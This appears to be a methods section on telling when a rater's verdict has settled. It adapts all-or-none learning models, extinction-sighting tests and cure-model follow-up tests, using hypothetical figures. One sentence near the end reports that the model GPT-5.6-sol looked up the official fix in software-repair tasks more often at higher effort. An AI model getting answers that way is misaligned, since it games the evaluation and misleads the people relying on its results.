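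The model gives an exact distribution for the trial of the last error. With *N* possible answers, a guess is wrong with probability 1 − 1/*N*. Let *b* be the probability that a student who has just guessed makes no more errors on that item. Either the student learns the item on that trial, or the student fails to learn it, guesses right on the next trial and is back in the same position. So *b* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*b*/*N*, which gives

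*b* = *c* / (1 − (1 − *c*)/*N*)

For the last error to fall on trial *k*, the student must fail to learn the item on the first *k* − 1 trials, guess wrong on trial *k*, and make no errors after that:

P(last error on trial *k*) = (1 − *c*)^(*k* − 1) × (1 − 1/*N*) × *b*

The students made 1.45 errors per item on average, which fixes *c* at 0.344. The model then predicts that the last error comes on trial 2.18 on average, and the observed average was 2.33. A rival model, in which the chance of an error shrinks by a constant fraction on every trial, has the same average learning curve but predicts 3.08.

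Bower's experiment also provides a count of reversals. Because there were only two possible answers, switching between right and wrong was the same as changing the answer. The students made 1.43 switches per item, compared with the 1.45 predicted by the all-or-none model and the 1.83 predicted by the gradual model.

An error shows that the student didn't know the item, so in this model the student is no further along than at the start. Bower describes this as resetting the clock. If the model is right, the number of errors still to come shouldn't depend on when the latest one occurred. In 760 learning sequences from 76 students, the average number of errors after an error was nearly the same whichever of the first six trials that error fell on. Under the gradual model, that average should have fallen by about a quarter from each trial to the next.

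### Is performance flat before the last error?

If learning happens all at once, a learner shouldn't improve before the last error. Suppes and Ginsberg (1963), in *A Fundamental Property of All-or-None Models*, tested this on seven experiments with children, adults and rats. They looked only at the trials before each learner's last error, because the last error is wrong by definition and including it would distort the success rate. In 16 tests, they found no significant change in that rate from one block of trials to the next.

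Averaging by trial number can hide improvement. Suppose every learner gets better shortly before their last error. Fast learners do this in the early trials and then leave the analysis, so their improved answers raise the early average and the curve looks flat. To avoid this, Suppes and Ginsberg divided each learner's trials before the last error into quarters. Six of the ten curves were not flat. In an experiment where students chose between two keys, the share of correct choices in successive quarters was 45, 45, 54 and 79 percent.

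Suppes and Ginsberg estimated that the all-or-none model accounts for roughly two thirds to three quarters of the data. They sketched an alternative with two all-or-none steps and a partly learned state between them. The formula for the last error fitted Bower's students well, but it fitted the rats and one group of children poorly.

The "last error" in these experiments also depended partly on a rule. Young children occasionally slip on things they know, so in one experiment the researchers treated a concept as learned after 16 correct answers in a row and ignored any later errors. Before their last error, these children were right about 80 percent of the time. At that rate, the next 16 answers would all be correct by luck about 3 percent of the time.

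### All-or-none settling

Carrying the model over to verdicts is an analogy, and an imperfect one, because Bower's students heard the right answer after every trial and raters usually don't. Suppose that before each new effort level, an unsettled verdict settles with probability *s*. If it doesn't settle, it reverses at that level with probability *r*. A verdict that has just reversed was unsettled at that point, so we can start counting from there. The chance that it stays unsettled and also doesn't reverse at the next level is *q* = (1 − *s*)(1 − *r*). After *w* quiet levels, the probability that it has settled is

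*A* / (*A* + *q*^*w*), where *A* = *s*(1 − *q*^*w*) / (1 − *q*)

Here *A* is the chance that the verdict settled at some point during the quiet stretch, and *q*^*w* is the chance that it was quiet throughout without settling. These are the results when *r* is 0.3:

| Quiet levels since the reversal | Settled, if *s* = 0.1 | Settled, if *s* = 0.02 | Settled, if *s* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 3% | 0% |
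| 3 | 45% | 12% | 0% |
| 6 | 80% | 35% | 0% |
| 10 | 96% | 73% | 0% |

Six levels without a reversal are good evidence of settling in the second column, weak evidence in the third and no evidence in the last. The trajectory looks the same in every case, so the analyst has to estimate *s* from many trajectories.

The model predicts that the overall reversal rate falls by the fraction *s* at each level as verdicts settle. But the rate should stay at *r* among the steps before each trajectory's last observed reversal. This holds even if more reversals lie beyond the budget, because a verdict that reverses later had not yet settled. If verdicts instead gradually become steadier, both rates should fall. A researcher can therefore test for sudden settling without knowing where the true last reversal is.

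The averaging problem applies here too. Trajectories that reverse often supply most of the late steps, so they can keep the average reversal rate up even while every trajectory's own rate is falling. Dividing each trajectory into quarters would help, but that requires far more than six recordings. For example, a trajectory whose last reversal comes at its third step has only two steps before it, which is too few to divide into quarters.

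Six levels are also too few to capture most last reversals in this example. With *s* at 0.1 and *r* at 0.3, the last reversal comes an average of 7.3 steps after the first verdict, and 43 percent of trajectories reverse again after the fifth step.

### Reversals as sightings of a rare species

Conservation biologists face a similar problem when nobody has seen a species for years. They rarely observe an extinction, so they infer it from the dates of past sightings. A verdict's reversals correspond to the sightings, and its settling corresponds to the extinction.

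In 1993, the statistician Andrew Solow proposed a test that assumes a constant sighting rate for as long as the species exists. For verdicts, suppose that a trajectory has *n* reversals within a budget *T*, the last of them at effort *t*. If the verdict is still unsettled, each reversal is equally likely to fall anywhere in the budget. The chance that all of them fall at or before *t* is

*p* = (*t* / *T*)^*n*

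If a verdict reverses four times, the last at 5 units of a 10-unit budget, *p* is 0.06. If it reverses only once, at 5 units, *p* is 0.5, which is no evidence of settling. For *p* to be 0.05 or less, a single reversal must fall in the first 5 percent of the budget, while four reversals can fall anywhere in the first 47 percent.

Solow also gave a Bayes factor, which measures how strongly the data favor one explanation over another. If the verdict could have settled at any point in the budget with equal probability, and the analyst has no prior information about the reversal rate, the factor in favor of settling is

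((*T* / *t*)^(*n* − 1) − 1) / (*n* − 1)

For four reversals with the last at 5 out of 10, the factor is 7/3, or about 2.3 to 1. For two reversals with the last at 5, it is 1 to 1. The analyst multiplies the factor by the prior odds, so someone who thought beforehand that one verdict in five had settled would, after seeing the four reversals, put the probability that this verdict had settled at 37 percent.

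If the hazard is constant per doubling of effort, none of the invented trajectories comes close to showing that its verdict has settled. P2's only reversal had a one in five chance of falling at the first of the five steps, so *p* is 0.2. For P3, P4 and Q3, *p* is 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4, and for Q4 it is 1 because the last reversal came at the final level. P2's reversal fell in the first of 31 minutes, so if the hazard is instead constant per minute, its *p* is 0.03. The same reversal is therefore weak or fairly strong evidence, depending on an assumption that can't be tested with P2's trajectory.

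A later version of the Bayes factor allows the reversal rate to fall in proportion to 1/*e*^*d*, where *e* is effort and *d* is between 0 and 1. It has the same form, with *n* replaced by *n*(1 − *d*). The four reversals above give even odds if *d* is 0.5 and favor an unsettled verdict by about 1.5 to 1 if *d* is 0.8. A second half without reversals is less surprising when reversals become rarer with effort anyway.

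False sightings are also a problem. Two reasonable ways of treating doubtful sightings of the ivory-billed woodpecker led to different conclusions about whether it is extinct. Similarly, a recording error near the end of the budget can make a settled verdict look as though it has just reversed.

Few trajectories have four reversals, so the practical approach is to fit one model to all trajectories, with random effects for raters and items. The model can estimate how often verdicts settle, but it gives little information about whether any particular verdict has settled.

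### Starting the clock at a reversal

Cure models are survival models for populations in which some people never have the event. Medical researchers use them for cancers that some patients survive without a relapse. The usual version divides the population into two groups:

*S*(*x*) = (1 − *p*) + *p* × *S*ᵤ(*x*)

Here *p* is the share of people who would eventually have the event, and *S*ᵤ(*x*) is the share of that group who haven't had it by time *x*. As *S*ᵤ falls to zero, the overall curve levels off at 1 − *p*, the cured fraction.

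A cure model for verdicts needs an event that researchers can observe, which rules out the last reversal. Researchers can instead start the clock at a reversal and treat the *next* reversal as the event. The cured fraction is then the share of reversals that are never followed by another. In the all-or-none example with *s* at 0.1 and *r* at 0.3, this share is 27 percent. Verdicts that have never reversed need a separate analysis that starts the clock at the first verdict.

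The invented data contain nine reversals, and the clock starts at each one. Eight have at least one later recording, and two of those eight are followed by another reversal at the next step. Five are still being followed at the second step, and two of those are followed by another reversal then. The survival curve falls to 6/8 and then to 6/8 × 3/5, or 45 percent, and stays flat. This does not establish that 45 percent of reversals are final.

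But the flat part consists of two steps from P2 and one from Q3. If the hazard stayed at 25 percent and no verdict ever settled, there would still be a 42 percent chance of seeing no reversal in those three steps.

When the clock starts at each reversal, late reversals get less follow-up than early ones. If late reversals are more likely to be final, the reversals with the longest follow-up don't represent the rest. Drawing separate curves for early and late reversals is one way to check for this. The analysis should also account for trajectories that contribute several reversals.

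### How a flat curve can mislead

A curve can level off because the remaining verdicts have settled or because they reverse very slowly. Suppose that after a reversal, 60 percent of verdicts have a 50 percent chance per minute of reversing again, and the other 40 percent have a 0.1 percent chance. After ten minutes, almost all of the first group have reversed. In a study of 50 such verdicts, about 20 remain, and the chance that none of them reverses between 10 and 32 minutes is 64 percent. If none does, the curve would be flat at about 40 percent over that period, although half of the remaining verdicts would reverse within another 12 hours of work.

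A cure model fitted to these data would probably put the cured fraction near 40 percent, when the true figure is zero. In *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) explain this problem by distinguishing two senses in which a model can be identifiable. The first is mathematical and requires that a complete survival curve can be split into cured and uncured parts in only one way, which is true of common cure models. The second is whether the cured fraction can be estimated from the part of the curve observed before the study ends. This requires follow-up to last until every uncured person could have had the event. Otherwise, researchers cannot tell whether a person who is event-free at the end is cured or would have had the event later.

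The tutorial therefore starts with medical judgment about late relapses before turning to the curve and formal tests. In its example of acute myeloid leukemia, doctors typically regard patients who survive five years as cured, though late relapses are possible. That judgment draws on long experience with the disease. Researchers who study verdicts have no comparable record of what happens after 50 or 500 hours of work on an item.

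Too little follow-up can also distort other estimates. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues cite a comparison of six cancer trials at two follow-up times. Early cure-model estimates of average survival sometimes differed meaningfully from later ones, and the direction of the difference was unpredictable.

### Tests of sufficient follow-up

Statisticians have proposed several tests of whether a study lasted long enough to estimate a cured fraction. A widely used one, by Maller and Zhou, starts from the assumption that follow-up was too short. It measures the gap between the last event and the longest follow-up time, then counts the events in a window of the same length just before the last event. With *M* events in that window and *n* people in the study, the estimated *p*-value is

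(1 − *M*/*n*)^*n*

If the final gap contains no events but would have contained several at the earlier pace, *p* is small and the test indicates sufficient follow-up. In a large study, *p* is close to exp(−*M*), so about three events in the window are enough to reach 0.05.

That standard is easy to meet. In the invented data, the last repeat reversal comes two steps after the one before it, and the longest follow-up is four steps. All four repeat reversals fall within the window, so *p* is (5/9)⁹, or 0.005. The follow-up would pass the test as sufficient because of the same three steps without a reversal that chance produces 42 percent of the time. The test relies on a large sample, and nine reversals are far too few, but it has problems in large samples too.

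Yuen and Musta (2024), in *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction*, applied the test to 1,233 American breast cancer patients with up to 347 months of follow-up. When they discarded the data after month 320, the test gave a *p* of 0.018, which counts as sufficient follow-up. But patients continued to die of breast cancer until month 341. With the data up to month 340, *p* went back up to 0.999, so a study can pass the test and then fail it after longer follow-up.

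Yuen and Musta also object to the strict definition of sufficient follow-up, which requires that no uncured person could have the event after the study ends. Cancer can return after 20 years, so hardly any study would qualify. They propose a weaker standard, "practically" sufficient follow-up, which allows up to a small share of the uncured group's events, such as 1 percent, to come after the study.

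The test assumes that events don't become more frequent late on. The analyst also has to name a time after which events practically never happen. The share of cases still to have an event is then at most the current rate multiplied by the time left. Suppose 0.05 percent of the original verdicts are reversing per minute when a study ends at 32 minutes. If no verdict reverses after 64 minutes, at most 1.6 percent are still to reverse. If reversals could continue until 1,024 minutes, the limit is about 50 percent.

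The choice of that final time can decide the result. For the full breast cancer data, with a 2.5 percent tolerance, the version of the test that Yuen and Musta prefer gave a *p* of 0.007 assuming that deaths from the cancer practically stop after 30 years, and 0.931 assuming 40. With a 1 percent tolerance, follow-up was insufficient under either assumption. Their test is more cautious than the older one and usually performed better in simulations. But to use it on verdicts, a researcher would have to specify the effort level at which reversals stop, which is most of what the test is meant to help establish.

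Xie, Escobar-Bach and Van Keilegom (2023), in *Testing for sufficient follow-up in censored survival data by using extremes*, start from the opposite assumption, that follow-up was long enough, and look for evidence against it. They compare the curve's level at the end of the study with an extrapolated level. To extrapolate, they measure the curve's rise over two equal stretches of time near the end and continue the pattern as a geometric series. If the share of people who have had the event rises by 8 points in the first stretch and 4 in the second, the next stretches should add 2 points, then 1, and so on, for 4 more points in total. A large extrapolated rise suggests that the study ended too soon.

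Failing to find such a rise is weak evidence that the study was long enough. In one set of simulations by Xie and colleagues, follow-up was too short and 30 percent of people were cured. The test detected the short follow-up in only 13 percent of samples of 400 people and 94 percent of samples of 1,800. The test also assumes a light tail, which roughly means that very late events are rare.

Two other approaches rely on a fitted curve. RECeUS, one of the methods in the tutorial by Mudunkotuwa and colleagues, first checks whether a model with a cured group fits better than one without. It then requires the estimated cured fraction to be above 2.5 percent. Its last step divides the estimated share of the uncured group still event-free at the end by the same share for the whole population, and the ratio must be below 5 percent. If 40 percent of reversals are final and 2 percent of the others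 have not yet been followed by another reversal, the ratio is 0.02/0.412, or 4.9 percent, which just passes.

Silva-Resende, Alvares and colleagues (2026), in *A Parametric Framework for Assessing and Estimating Sufficient Follow-Up Time*, also estimate how much longer a study would need to run. They fit a Weibull curve, a flexible standard form, to the uncured group and compare the cured fraction it implies with the observed plateau. They then solve for the time at which the uncured survivors fall below a chosen tolerance. If the uncured group's survival is exp(−(*x*/*λ*)^*k*), only a share *δ* remains at

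*x* = *λ*(−ln *δ*)^(1/*k*)

The required follow-up time would be useful for planning a verdict study, but it depends heavily on the shape *k*. With *λ* at 10 minutes and a tolerance of 1 percent, it is 46 minutes if *k* is 1 and 212 minutes if *k* is 0.5. The shape has to be estimated from reversals within the budget, and the formula assumes that the same curve continues beyond the budget.

### Reversals that become rarer but never stop

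The most serious difficulty is that reversals can become steadily rarer without ever stopping, as they do when their rate is constant per doubling. Independent reversals then occur at a rate of *a*/*e*, where *e* is total effort, and the expected number between two effort levels is

*a* × ln(*e*₂/*e*₁)

Each doubling of effort brings 0.69*a* reversals on average and each tenfold increase brings 2.3*a*, without end, so no verdict ever settles.

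If the rate is *a*/*e*² instead, the expected number of reversals beyond a budget *B* is *a*/*B*, which shrinks as the budget grows. The rate falls fast enough that every verdict has a last reversal, but unlike in Bower's model, there is no moment at which the verdict settles.

More generally, if the reversal rate is proportional to 1/*e*^*d*, verdicts eventually settle when *d* is greater than 1 and never settle when it is 1 or less. The table shows how many further reversals to expect per trajectory after a study in which the last doubling of effort brought an average of 0.04 reversals.

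| *d* | In the next doubling | In the next ten doublings | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.40 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 0.037 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 1.5 | 0.028 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The forecasts for the next doubling of effort differ by at most a factor of two, but those for all future effort range from 0.04 reversals to infinitely many. The top two rows are almost indistinguishable in the short run.

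If *d* had to be either 1 or 2, about a dozen pooled reversals over a 32-fold range of effort would usually be enough to tell which. Estimating *d* without that restriction is harder. Over the same range, its standard error is roughly 1/√*n* for *n* independent reversals when *d* is near 1, so reliably telling 1.1 from 1 would take about 800 reversals. The nine invented reversals give an estimate of about 1.2, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.6 to 1.9, which is compatible both with verdicts that never settle and with verdicts that settle fairly soon.

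Even that calculation assumes a single rate of decline over the whole budget. Early reversals may come mostly from misreadings that raters soon correct, and later ones from a slower process that is hard to estimate from early data. In the last doubling of effort, 58 percent of reversals would fall in the first half of the added effort if *d* is 1, and 67 percent if *d* is 2. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 280 reversals in the last doubling, or about 7,000 trajectories if 4 percent of verdicts reverse during it.

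A mixture of the two processes is even harder to detect. Suppose the reversal rate is 1/*e*² + 0.02/*e*, with effort measured in minutes. Among 100 trajectories, we would expect about 12 reversals between 8 and 32 minutes, compared with about 9 without the slow second term. Chance could easily account for this difference, even though verdicts settle only if the second term is absent.

In this example, though, the difference would hardly matter in practice, because the slow term adds only 0.14 expected reversals per trajectory even if the rater works a thousand times as long. One can reasonably treat such a verdict as settled for most purposes, as long as the claim states the range of effort it covers.

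Tests that assume light tails also work poorly when the reversal rate declines slowly. Suppose raters give a first verdict at effort 1 and the reversal rate at effort *e* is 1/*e*, so that half of the remaining verdicts reverse at each doubling of effort. By 32 units, about 3 percent haven't yet reversed, and all of them eventually will. The extrapolation that Xie and colleagues use, applied to the last 16 units, predicts only one more percentage point of reversals. It misses two thirds of those still to come because its geometric series shrinks too fast.

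More data of the same kind can narrow the estimate of *d* within the budget but can't show that *d* stays the same beyond it. Any pattern of reversals up to 32 minutes is compatible with a reversal rate that either drops to zero or rises at 33 minutes.

### A new kind of effort

A verdict that more work of one kind would not reverse might still change under another kind. Suppose a rater has reread an item for 32 minutes, and the reversal rate after *e* minutes of rereading is 1/*e*² per minute. We would then expect only 0.03 further reversals from rereading. Suppose the rater then opens the sources for the first time, and reversals from this work follow the same formula on a new clock that starts at 1 minute. We would expect 0.97 reversals by the time that clock reaches 32. These numbers are hypothetical, but a lack of reversals late in the rereading would not be a reason to rule them out.

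The same thing can happen within a single effort scale. In the software-repair tasks, for example, GPT-5.6-sol looked up the official fix more often at higher effort. Extrapolating from the lower settings wouldn't predict the reversals that such lookups could cause.

A researcher can test whether reversals restart by taking verdicts that have not changed for several effort levels and randomly dividing them into two groups. Raters in the first group spend another 32 minutes rereading, and raters in the second spend 32 minutes consulting the sources. If 2 percent of verdicts reverse in the first group and 15 percent in the second, the earlier lack of reversals showed mainly that more rereading would change few verdicts.
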